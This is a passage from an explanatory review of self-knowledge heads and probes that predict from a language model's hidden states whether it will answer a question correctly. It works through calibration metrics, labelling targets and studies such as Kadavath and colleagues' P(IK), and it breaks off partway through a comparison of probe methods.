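# Trained heads and probes that predict whether a language model knows an answer

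## What a self-knowledge head is and how it is scored

A self-knowledge head is a small trained output that reads a language model's internal state and estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained one at the AI company Anthropic. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the head estimated an 18% chance that the model would answer correctly. It made this estimate before the model had written any of its answer or been shown a candidate answer to judge.

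Kadavath and colleagues called this forecast P(IK), for "I know". Here "know" means only that the model will answer correctly when it picks its words at random according to its own probabilities. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) instead uses P(IK) for the measured share of correct answers among 20 attempts at a question, with no head involved. That share estimates the model's expected accuracy, which a head tries to predict, so the share and the head's forecast need separate names.

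### From a question to a number

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector (a list of numbers) for every token position, called the hidden state. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), each hidden state has 2,560 entries. The model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 29 hidden states of 2,048 entries at each position, one for the input and one for each of its 28 layers.

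Most heads read the hidden state at the last token of the question. Each position in these models draws only on the text before it, so the last position is the first one where the vector can reflect the whole question. It is also where the model is about to produce the first token of its answer. The exact spot varies:

- Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, take the question's final token, at whichever layer works best.
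- Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also search over the last few tokens of the chat template, the fixed text that separates a user's message from the model's reply.
- Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, average the last token's vectors across layers.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) pool vectors over many positions, including those of the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Their head therefore has access to more than the question, so its results do not directly show what a model's state reveals before it starts writing.

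Turning the vector into a probability takes two steps. The head multiplies each entry $h_i$ of the hidden state by a learned weight $w_i$ and adds up the products together with a constant $b$. It then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function:

$$z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b, \qquad \hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives the same formula for its probes. In an invented example, the hidden state is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.4, 0.6, −1) and the constant is −1.2. The products are 0.8, −0.6 and −0.5. Adding them to the constant gives a $z$ of −1.5, and the sigmoid of that is 0.18. A real head does the same sum over thousands of entries.

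To set the weights, a researcher has the model answer many questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and adjusts the weights until the head's output is high before right answers and low before wrong ones. A probe is a small classifier trained this way while the model stays frozen. A value head is an extra output layer that gives one number, and researchers usually train it together with the whole model. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022, so training could also change the hidden states that their head read, which doesn't happen with a probe.

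Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use an even simpler method. They average the hidden states that preceded right answers, do the same for wrong answers, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction. Once the hidden states have been collected, fitting takes under three minutes on an ordinary processor. The raw score can be any positive or negative number. It ranks questions, but converting it to a probability requires fitting another function.

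A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the coming answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out that the model may not use that information.

### Four figures that all go by the name of confidence

Given the question "Who was the first president of the United States?", a head outputs its number immediately. Three other numbers are easy to mistake for it.

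The token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer as it writes them. If the model gives "George" a probability of 0.8 and then "Washington" 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. Longer answers get lower products, so researchers often use a per-token average instead (here the geometric mean, about 0.85). Both figures apply to one wording of the answer, so a model that splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington" will look unsure, although both are correct.

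To get P(True), Kadavath and colleagues use a second prompt that repeats the question, adds a proposed answer, and offers the options "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability that the model puts on "True". It applies to a claim, whereas P(IK) is about whether the model can answer a question. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the statement that Sydney is the capital of France, which should get a low P(True), and the question "What is the capital of France?", which should get a high P(IK) from the same model. Yang and colleagues use a question-only variant of P(True), in which they show the model no answer, ask whether it can answer the question, and take the probability of "Yes". This variant estimates the same thing as a head does, but without a trained output.

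Verbalised confidence is what the model writes, such as "80%", when someone asks how sure it is, either before or after it answers.

| Source of confidence | Needs an answer first? | Needs labelled data? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head on the question | No | Yes, marked answers from the model in question | Hidden states |
| Token probability | Yes | No | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | Yes | No, though worked examples in the prompt help | Token probabilities |
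| P(True), question-only variant | No | No | Token probabilities |
| Verbalised confidence | Either way | No | Text only |

The column on labelled data is not clear-cut, because Yang and colleagues also tested the question-only P(True) and verbalised confidence after recalibration, which adjusts the scores with a simple fitted function so that they match observed success rates. Recalibration uses marked answers, just as training a head does. Comparing a trained head with unadjusted P(True) therefore partly measures the benefit of having those answers.

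For many users, access determines which method they can use. Only a model's developer, or someone running a model with public weights, can read hidden states. Access to token probabilities varies between commercial services. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI has stopped returning them for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never offered them. Forum posts suggest that availability also varies between model versions. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, on OpenAI's forum, a user describes getting token probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's forum, a user reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

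The four figures can disagree for a single model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated verbalised confidence, or the reverse. Calling a model well calibrated therefore means little without specifying which figure is meant.

### Scoring a head on five questions

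Calculating any of these figures requires the score for each question and a mark for whether the answer was right. The mark can be wrong. In an example from Sarfati and colleagues, plain text matching would mark "the FBI" wrong because the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", so they have another language model do the marking.

Suppose a head scores five questions and the model then answers them.

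| Question | Head's score | Model's answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Right | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Right | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.1 | Wrong | 0.01 |

**AUROC** measures ranking. Sarfati and colleagues explain it as a bet that a question the model got right has a higher score than one it got wrong. AUROC is the share of such bets won across all pairs, with ties counting half. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The head misranks only the pair of question 4 (0.3, right) and question 3 (0.6, wrong), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

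**Calibration** is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the questions that a calibrated head scores at 0.7, the model gets 70% right. This is a property of groups, and no single question can confirm or refute it. The usual summary is the **expected calibration error (ECE)**. It sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

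$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|$$

With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds questions 1 to 3, with an average score of 0.77 and two of three right, a gap of 0.10. The lower bin holds questions 4 and 5, with an average score of 0.2 and one of two right, a gap of 0.30. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18. With ten bins of equal width, each question has its own bin and the ECE rises to 0.34. With a single bin it falls to 0.06. Five questions are far too few for a real estimate, but the ECE depends on binning even with more data. Papers bin differently, so small differences in ECE between them mean little. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten of equal width, and *Language Model Uncertainty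 Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses twenty.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the head's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.91, which gives a Brier score of 0.182. Computing it requires no bins, and a head gets its best expected Brier score only by outputting the true probabilities. Some papers replace the 0 or 1 outcome with the share of right answers over many attempts, which changes the scale.

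A rule that gives every question a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, with an ECE of 0 under any binning, because the model got three of five questions right. But it couldn't distinguish the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. Dividing each of the head's scores by ten produces the opposite failure, since it keeps the questions in the same order but makes the scores badly calibrated.

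| Scores | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.182 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |
| The head's scores divided by ten | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.524 |

The constant rule has the best ECE. The head and its shrunken copy have the same AUROC, because shrinking the scores doesn't change their order. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* describes an extreme case in which the ranking is perfect but no score exceeds 0.001.

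The Brier score is sensitive to both faults, and in this example it ranks the predictors correctly. But it combines the faults into one number that also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If a model gets 95% of a test right, always predicting 0.95 earns a Brier score of 0.0475 without distinguishing between any of the questions. Kadavath and colleagues found that their small models failed nearly every problem on some tasks, so P(True) values near zero scored very well. A Brier score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the constant rule's score on the same questions. In the example, the head's 0.182 is about a quarter below the constant rule's 0.240.

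A paper has to report ranking and calibration separately, because a good result on one is no evidence of a good result on the other. Poor calibration can also be easier to fix than poor ranking. Someone with a few marked answers could correct scores that are all ten times too small by multiplying them by ten, but no adjustment to a set of identical 0.6s will make them rank questions.

### What people want from such a head

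A system with a reliable head could decline to answer questions it would get wrong, or pass them to a person or a stronger model. It could also decide how much computation to use on each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose among several models for each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Yang and colleagues observe that if a confidence score requires a finished answer, the computation it was meant to help allocate has already been used, while reading a probe takes less computation than generating one token.

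Whether poor ranking or poor calibration causes problems depends on how the scores are used. Sending the lowest-scoring tenth of questions to a person requires only a good ranking. A rule such as "answer only if the chance of being right is above 90%" also requires calibration, and with the shrunken scores above it would block every answer.

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they call their review illustrative and not exhaustive. The evidence on heads comes from research papers. Judging the heads requires knowing how well calibrated they are, whether they predict success better than the probabilities the model already produces without extra training, and whether they still work on kinds of questions that were absent from their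 training data.

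## What the head is asked to predict, and what it could achieve at best

The meaning of a head's number depends on how researchers turned the model's answers into labels. Kadavath and colleagues had their model answer each training question 30 times at temperature 1, where a model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The head receives the same input for all 30 copies, so it has to give them all the same number, which cannot match both labels.

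The training loss settles the compromise. Kadavath and colleagues used cross-entropy, under which a prediction $q$ costs $-\ln q$ on a copy marked "I know" and $-\ln(1-q)$ on a copy marked "I don't know". The average cost over the 30 copies is

$$L(q) = -\tfrac{2}{3}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = -\frac{2/3}{q} + \frac{1/3}{1-q}.$$

The slope $L'(q)$ is zero when $2(1-q) = q$, so the loss is lowest at $q = 2/3$. The loss there is 0.637, compared with 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.838 for a prediction of 0.9. For any share $p$ of right answers, the same steps give a minimum at $q = p$. The head's best possible output is therefore the model's expected accuracy on the question.

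*Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes a probe that uses the fraction of right answers directly as a "soft label", which gives the same cross-entropy as copying the questions. Squared error is also minimized at the average label. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) used squared error in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* to fit linear probes to the share of right answers among five.

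Five answers give a rough label. If the expected accuracy is 2/3, the share of right answers among five has a standard error of 0.21, compared with 0.09 for 30 answers and 0.05 for 100. This noise seems to do little harm in training, since the labels are right on average and their errors partly cancel over thousands of questions. When Yang and colleagues trained probes with 10 answers per question instead of 100, the Brier score on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, worsened from 0.110 to 0.112 for the open model Olmo-3-7B and improved slightly for two other models. By the same logic, one randomly sampled answer per question gives the noisiest version of this label.

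### Labels from a single fixed answer

Temperature zero changes the target. The model always picks the most likely next token, so it gives the same answer every time and each question's label is fixed at 0 or 1. For example, a model might answer each of two questions correctly 40% of the time at temperature 1, with every answer one token long. On the first question, the other 60% is split evenly among six wrong answers, so the right answer is the most likely and the temperature-zero label is 1. On the second, a single wrong answer gets the whole 60%, so the label is 0. A perfect head trained on answers sampled at temperature 1 would output 0.4 for both questions, while one trained on temperature-zero answers would output 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

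Real heads trained on temperature-zero answers still output numbers like 0.7. Here, 0.7 means that the model's fixed answers are right for 70% of the questions that the head can't distinguish from one another. The uncertainty comes from the head's limits, since the model's answer to each question is not random.

Lugoloobi and colleagues treat expected accuracy, success at temperature zero and success by majority vote as separate prediction targets. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, their linear probes had an AUROC of 0.84 for temperature-zero success and 0.76 for a majority vote over five answers. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probes did better on the majority vote, with 0.85 against 0.68 for temperature-zero success. They suggest that a deterministic answer is a less noisy target, which fits the results for the mathematics model but not the general one. A probe's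 score can therefore change by 0.17 when only the definition of success changes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predict whether the single answer the model is about to give will be correct, and *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses labels for whether the model's first attempt at a program passed its tests, so neither score directly measures how well a probe predicts expected accuracy.

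Expected accuracy also depends on temperature, though only slightly in the cases Yang and colleagues checked. Lowering Olmo-3-7B's temperature from 0.6 to 0.15 raised its average accuracy on TriviaQA from 48.8% to 49.6% and barely changed the ranking of questions (a rank correlation of 0.95). Expected accuracy on individual questions can change more. Lowering the temperature of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b from 1.0 to 0.25 changed the expected accuracy of a TriviaQA question by a root-mean-square of about 0.14. A head trained on answers sampled at one temperature therefore learns targets that are slightly wrong for another.

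### Capability calibration and response calibration

In February 2026 Yang and colleagues named the two targets *response calibration* and *capability calibration*. Response calibration compares a confidence score with whether one particular answer is right, while capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) has since applied the distinction to models that take audio input.

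Whether a single sampled answer is right can differ greatly from the model's expected accuracy on that question, which is the share of right answers over many samples. Yang and colleagues compared the two for Olmo-3-7B on TriviaQA, sampling one answer per question for the first target. Expected accuracy ranged from 0 to 1 both among questions whose single answer was wrong and among those whose single answer was right.

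Perfect capability calibration is stricter than calibration in the usual sense, because it requires the score to equal the expected accuracy on every question. A rule that always outputs the model's average accuracy on the test therefore fails unless all the questions are equally hard.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the two targets have different ideal scores. The ideal score for one particular answer is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, while the ideal score for expected accuracy is the expected accuracy itself. This is correct, but only a method that has access to the answer can achieve the 0-or-1 ideal. A head that reads only the question must predict before the answer is sampled, so its best forecast for a randomly sampled answer is still the expected accuracy.

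Some algebra shows why. Let $s$ be the head's score, $p$ the expected accuracy, and $C$ the outcome of one sampled answer, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-C)^2\big] = p(s-1)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = s^2 - 2ps + p = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Averaging over $N$ questions gives the decomposition in Yang and colleagues' paper:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(s_i-C_i)^2\big]}_{\text{Brier score against single answers}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i-p_i)^2}_{\text{Brier score against expected accuracy}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

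The last term is the variance of the outcomes. It is 0 for a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time. It doesn't contain $s$, so no head can reduce it. If the expected accuracies of a test's questions were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect head would still have a Brier score of 0.167 against single answers, and a head that always predicted 0.5 would score 0.25.

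Since the extra term is the same for every head, both scores rank heads in the same order, on average, when the questions are the same. Chance can still change the order when heads are scored on only one answer per question. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, verbalised confidence had a better Brier score against expected accuracy than a probe did. When Yang and colleagues simulated scoring with one answer per question, the probe scored better in 12.3% of trials.

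### Why Brier scores from different papers don't compare

Kadavath and colleagues used yet another target for testing. They trained on all 30 labels, but for Brier scores they rounded the share of right answers to 1 if it was above one half and to 0 otherwise. For a question with an expected accuracy of 2/3, the three targets give these squared errors:

| Target | Head predicts 2/3 | Head predicts 1 |
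|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 0 | 0.111 |
| Single sampled answers | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| Share of right answers, rounded to 1 | 0.111 | 0 |

The prediction of 2/3 is perfect, but its Brier score is 0, 0.222 or 0.111 depending on the target. With the rounded label, it even scores worse than an overconfident prediction of 1. Kadavath and colleagues trained their head on one target and scored it against another. Their largest model's head had a Brier score of 0.151 on TriviaQA, and the Olmo-3-7B probe had 0.110, but these scores don't show which one predicts better.

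There are intermediate cases because nobody can sample infinitely many answers. Scoring against the share of right answers among $k$ samples adds $p(1-p)/k$ to the squared error. In the example, this is 0.044 with five samples and 0.002 with the 100 that Yang and colleagues used for testing. Paganelli and colleagues have five samples per question but score the head against each answer separately, so their Brier scores include the full 0.222.

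AUROC has the same problem. Suppose half the questions in a test have an expected accuracy of 0.9 and half have 0.6, and a head predicts both exactly. Of the right answers, 60% come from the easier questions, and of the wrong answers, 80% come from the harder ones. A randomly chosen right answer then has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time and ties with it 44% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.70. No head that reads only the question could do better on this test, though 0.70 would look mediocre in a results table. Against rounded labels, a perfect head always has an AUROC of 1, provided the test includes questions with expected accuracies on both sides of one half.

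### Two uses that need expected accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested whether the choice of target matters in practice by predicting *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. This chance is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the expected accuracy. They compared a probe trained on expected accuracy with an oracle given only whether one sampled answer was right, so it sets $p$ to 1 or 0. The figures below are mean squared errors on MATH-500.

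| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Single-answer oracle | 0.0349 | 0.0497 | 0.0661 | 0.0804 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Probe | 0.0373 | 0.0336 | 0.0219 | 0.0148 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single-answer oracle | 0.0542 | 0.0884 | 0.1251 | 0.1536 |
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0.0471 | 0.0417 | 0.0265 | 0.0134 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Single-answer oracle | 0.0243 | 0.0337 | 0.0400 | 0.0440 |
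| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.0216 | 0.0102 | 0.0068 | 0.0028 |

The oracle's error grows with $k$ because it predicts zero whenever the one sampled answer is wrong. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, that answer will probably be wrong. The oracle then predicts a 0% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while the true chance is 96%.

This is good evidence against treating one outcome as a probability, but weaker evidence for the probe. At pass@64, almost any estimate above zero gives a prediction close to 1, which is nearly always right on MATH-500. Verbalised confidence from gpt-oss-20b had the same pass@64 error as the probe, 0.0028. The oracle is also an easy baseline to beat, since nobody would conclude from one failure that all 64 attempts will fail. The comparison also doesn't include a probe trained on one sampled answer per question, which would have the same ideal output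 as the probe in the table.

On problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the probe for Qwen3-8B did worse than the oracle up to pass@16 (0.250 against 0.231) and better only at pass@64 (0.299 against 0.417). Yang and colleagues also used the probes to draw pass@k curves for whole datasets, and most of these fitted the real curves poorly. Curves drawn from the exact expected accuracies matched the real ones almost perfectly, so the poor fit comes from the probes and not from the target they predict.

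The other use is dividing a fixed number of attempts among many questions so that the model solves as many as possible. After $k$ attempts at a question with expected accuracy $p$, one more attempt raises the expected number of solved questions by $p(1-p)^k$. The best policy gives each attempt to the question where this gain is largest. With three attempts for two questions whose expected accuracies are 0.9 and 0.3, the gains are 0.9 and then 0.09 for the easy question, and 0.3 and then 0.21 for the hard one, so the hard question should get two of the three attempts.

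For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, Yang and colleagues found that allocation by exact expected accuracy solved the most problems at every budget. It beat the single-answer oracle, which, after one failure on each, doesn't distinguish a problem the model solves 30% of the time from one it never solves. The probe consistently beat an even split, and verbalised confidence did about as well as the probe. The policy relies on a way to recognise a right answer among the attempts, such as tests for a program.

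### Why calibration in training guarantees nothing on new questions

Cross-entropy and squared error are *proper* losses, meaning that their expected value is lowest at the true probability. Training with them doesn't guarantee a calibrated head because, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, it searches only a restricted family of predictors, probably none of which gives the true probabilities. A linear probe, for instance, can only weight the entries of a hidden state. They prove that a predictor is still close to calibrated if no gentle adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss by much.

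If a probe has a sigmoid output and a free constant $b$, then at the minimum of the cross-entropy its average prediction on the training questions equals the model's average accuracy on them. This is because the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ is the sum of the differences between predictions and labels, and at the minimum that slope is zero. The guarantee doesn't extend to other questions, because the loss covers only the training questions.

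Suppose that the hidden states for a new type of question all differ from the familiar ones by the same vector $\Delta$, perhaps because the prompt has a different format. The head's logit, the number $z$ that goes into the sigmoid, then changes by $w\cdot\Delta$ on every question. If the training questions never varied in that direction, the training labels contain no information about what the weights there should be. Let the change be −3, and let the head be otherwise perfect:

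| True expected accuracy | Correct logit | Shifted logit | Head's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | −2.59 | 0.07 |

The easier question still has the higher score, so AUROC stays the same. But the head now predicts that the model will usually fail on questions it usually gets right. With equal numbers of the two questions, the Brier score against expected accuracy rises from 0 to 0.315, while a constant prediction of 0.75 would score 0.0225. Recalibrating on some marked answers to the new type of question would correct this by adding 3 to every logit.

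Changing the language has a similar effect. Paganelli and colleagues translated 3,000 English MATH problems into nine other languages and applied probes trained on English to the translations. The probes still ranked problems usefully, but their probabilities became less accurate. Spreading the same number of training examples over all ten languages reduced the ECE by 38% to 69%, depending on the model, and also improved the ranking. Real changes are thus more complicated than a uniform shift, and when they alter the order of the scores, adding a constant to the logits can't restore it.

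### Success without knowledge

Even a perfect estimate of expected accuracy may not measure knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite integer is a product of two smaller whole numbers, and 74 of the integers in that range are composite. A model that picked an integer at random from the range would be right 74% of the time, so an ideal head would output 0.74. It would output the same value for a trivia question that the model gets right 74% of the time because it half remembers the answer.

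The difference hardly matters for deciding whether to pass the question to a stronger model, since 26% of the answers are wrong in both cases. It does matter if the score is taken as evidence of what the model knows. The model that picks integers at random could have a score of 0.74 on Evans's question and still be unable to tell whether 51 is composite.

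## Training a head and testing it on the same kind of question

Researchers were training separate predictors of a model's success before 2022. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) worked with a model that answers a question by picking out a phrase from a passage, and trained a predictor so that the system could decline to answer when the model was likely to be wrong. The predictor was a random forest (a vote among many small decision trees) with seven inputs: the lengths of the passage and the chosen answer, and the model's five highest answer probabilities. On a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the system could answer 56% of them while keeping 80% of its answers right. Using only the model's top probability, it could answer 48% at the same accuracy, and a perfect predictor would have allowed 75%. The random forest read no hidden states,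 so it wasn't a self-knowledge head, but it was also a small classifier trained on a model's answers marked right or wrong.

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied BlenderBot, a chatbot that got only 4.8% of TriviaQA questions right but answered 29% of them in a confident tone. They trained a small network on the chatbot's hidden states for 50,000 questions and answers to predict whether the answers were right. The network's ECE was 0.018, which is less impressive than it looks because a constant prediction of 4.8% would be perfectly calibrated. The average cross-entropy is more informative. It was 0.165 for the network, compared with about 0.193 for the constant prediction and 0.180 for a version that read only the question's hidden states. A separate language model, BERT, reached 0.164 after fine-tuning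 on the text alone, so this result didn't require the chatbot's hidden states.

The predictor was still useful. Mielke and colleagues had a second model reword the chatbot's answers so that they sounded confident only when the predictor's score was high. The share of confidently worded answers that were right rose from 14% to 39%.

### The P(IK) procedure

Kadavath and colleagues used four language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, all without post-training. For trivia questions the procedure was as follows:

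1. Put ten other TriviaQA questions, with their answers, in front of each question. These examples show the model the expected form of an answer, which matters because the marking is a simple comparison of strings.
2. Sample 30 answers at temperature 1, mark them, and make one labeled copy of the whole prompt for each, as explained earlier.
3. Add a value head to the model. The head gives a number at every token position, but the loss counts only the number at the last token of the question.
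4. Fine-tune the whole model together with the head, at a third of the learning rate used in pretraining and with 7,680 examples in each update.
5. On held-out questions, take the head's number at the last token and compare it with the share of right answers among the model's samples.

The unusually large batch of 7,680 examples, as many as 256 questions supply, reduces the noise from contradictory labels. Even if the head already predicts the right share for a question, each copy pushes the prediction toward its own label, and the pushes cancel only over all 30 copies. A small batch might contain only one of those copies and so move the weights away from a correct prediction. In a large batch, the random parts of the pushes largely cancel. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that a larger than normal batch was important for learning and attributed this to the noisy labels.

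Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to state its forecast in words. The prompt was "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and the model learned to reply with a percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They had hoped that a model trained this way could adapt to a new type of question after a few examples in the prompt. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they chose the value head, which lets a researcher read the score at any token position and watch it change over the course of a question. But a new head starts with untrained weights and gives useless numbers until someone fine-tunes it, whereas a model can state a percentage without any extra training. They thought the worded version was worth another attempt.

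### Results on held-out trivia questions

On held-out TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's head had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151, both computed with the rounded labels described earlier. The AUROC means that in 86% of pairs, a question the model usually gets right scored higher than one it usually gets wrong. The Brier score is harder to interpret without the share of questions labeled 1. Predicting that share for every question would score 0.25 if the share were 50%, much worse than the head, but 0.16 if it were 80%, only slightly worse.

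Kadavath and colleagues describe the large models' heads as very well calibrated on TriviaQA, and their curves show higher calibration error for the smallest models. Good calibration is roughly what the training should produce when the training and test questions come from the same source.

It is less clear that ranking improves with size. In a different experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained heads on two 12-billion-parameter models, and these heads had AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.872 on TriviaQA. The 52-billion-parameter model had no visible advantage, although the tests aren't identical because each head predicts its own model's answers. Adding arithmetic, story completion and Python programming to the larger model's training data for the head raised its TriviaQA AUROC only slightly, to 0.873. On those three added tasks, the same head had AUROCs between 0.853 and 0.987.

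### Probes on a frozen model

Fine-tuning the whole model changes it, but the labels describe the original model's answers, so anyone who wants both those answers and the score has to keep two sets of weights. A probe adds a few thousand weights to the original model and does not change its answers. It also gives cleaner evidence about that model, because the information it uses was in the hidden states before the probe was trained.

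A linear probe can use only what a weighted sum can extract from the hidden state it is given. Fine-tuning can change the earlier layers so that more of the relevant information reaches the head.

A probe's weights usually come from logistic regression or from the difference of means described earlier. The difference of means has nothing to tune, but it ignores how much each entry varies for unrelated reasons. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and each is 2 higher on average before a right answer. The first varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 10. The difference of means weights them equally, so the second entry's noise hides most of the signal in the first, and the AUROC is 0.61 if the variation follows a bell curve. Logistic regression gives the second entry about a hundredth of the first entry's weight and reaches 0.92. Rescaling the entries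 before taking the difference of means would nearly fix this problem, but it wouldn't help if several entries shared the same noise.

The two methods can give very different directions on real hidden states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the directions they gave for separating refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, were 63° apart. The angle may be different for separating right answers from wrong ones.

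Training a probe also requires choosing which layer it reads. Trying every layer and reporting the best test score inflates the result, because some layers do well on a particular test by luck. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* avoids this with nested cross-validation. Its author set aside a fifth of the questions, chose the layer by repeatedly splitting the other four fifths, and then scored the chosen probe on the part set aside. He repeated this with 50 random splits. He tried eight layers, all in the last quarter of the network, and layer 30 of 36 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits. The best and worst layers differed by just 0.005 in the average score used to choose between them, so the choice hardly mattered for this model.

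### Estimating knowledge of a person or place

Some probes don't need a question. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave a model only a name, in a prompt such as "This document describes Napoleon". Their probe then predicted the share of common questions about Napoleon that the model would answer correctly. Its input was the hidden state at the last token of the name, averaged over three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the network. The researchers used 3,472 people, places and works, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and tested the probe on names it had not been trained on.

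Across six models, including GPT2-XL and Llama 2, the probe's predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page, a simple measure of fame, correlated with accuracy at 0.32 at most. Even a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, though part of that is unavoidable because five questions give only a rough measure of a model's knowledge of a subject. The probe also overestimated accuracy on subjects where the model did poorly and underestimated it on subjects where the model did well.

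Gottesman and Geva then changed the model's knowledge by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia passages about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. They kept using the probe they had trained on the original model. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's score rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but the probe's scores for them hardly changed. In 85 cases picked because they showed this mismatch, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49.

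The fine-tuned model apparently still contained the information. When the researchers copied hidden states from the middle of the model past most of its later layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The probe had picked up information that the model no longer used in its answers. Any probe that reads a middle layer runs this risk, since later layers can change what the model writes.

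A score for a name also can't show which facts the model is missing. Gottesman and Geva give the example of a model that would answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly. That score doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended, whereas P(IK) predicts whether it can answer that specific question.

### What a frozen probe gives up

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared probes on a frozen model with methods that also train the model. All their methods receive both the question and the model's proposed answer, so they estimate whether that answer is right, as P(True) does, and none is a strict P(IK).

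They tested three methods on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and on the chat version of each:

- **Probe:** a small neural network reads the last layer's hidden state, and the model stays frozen.
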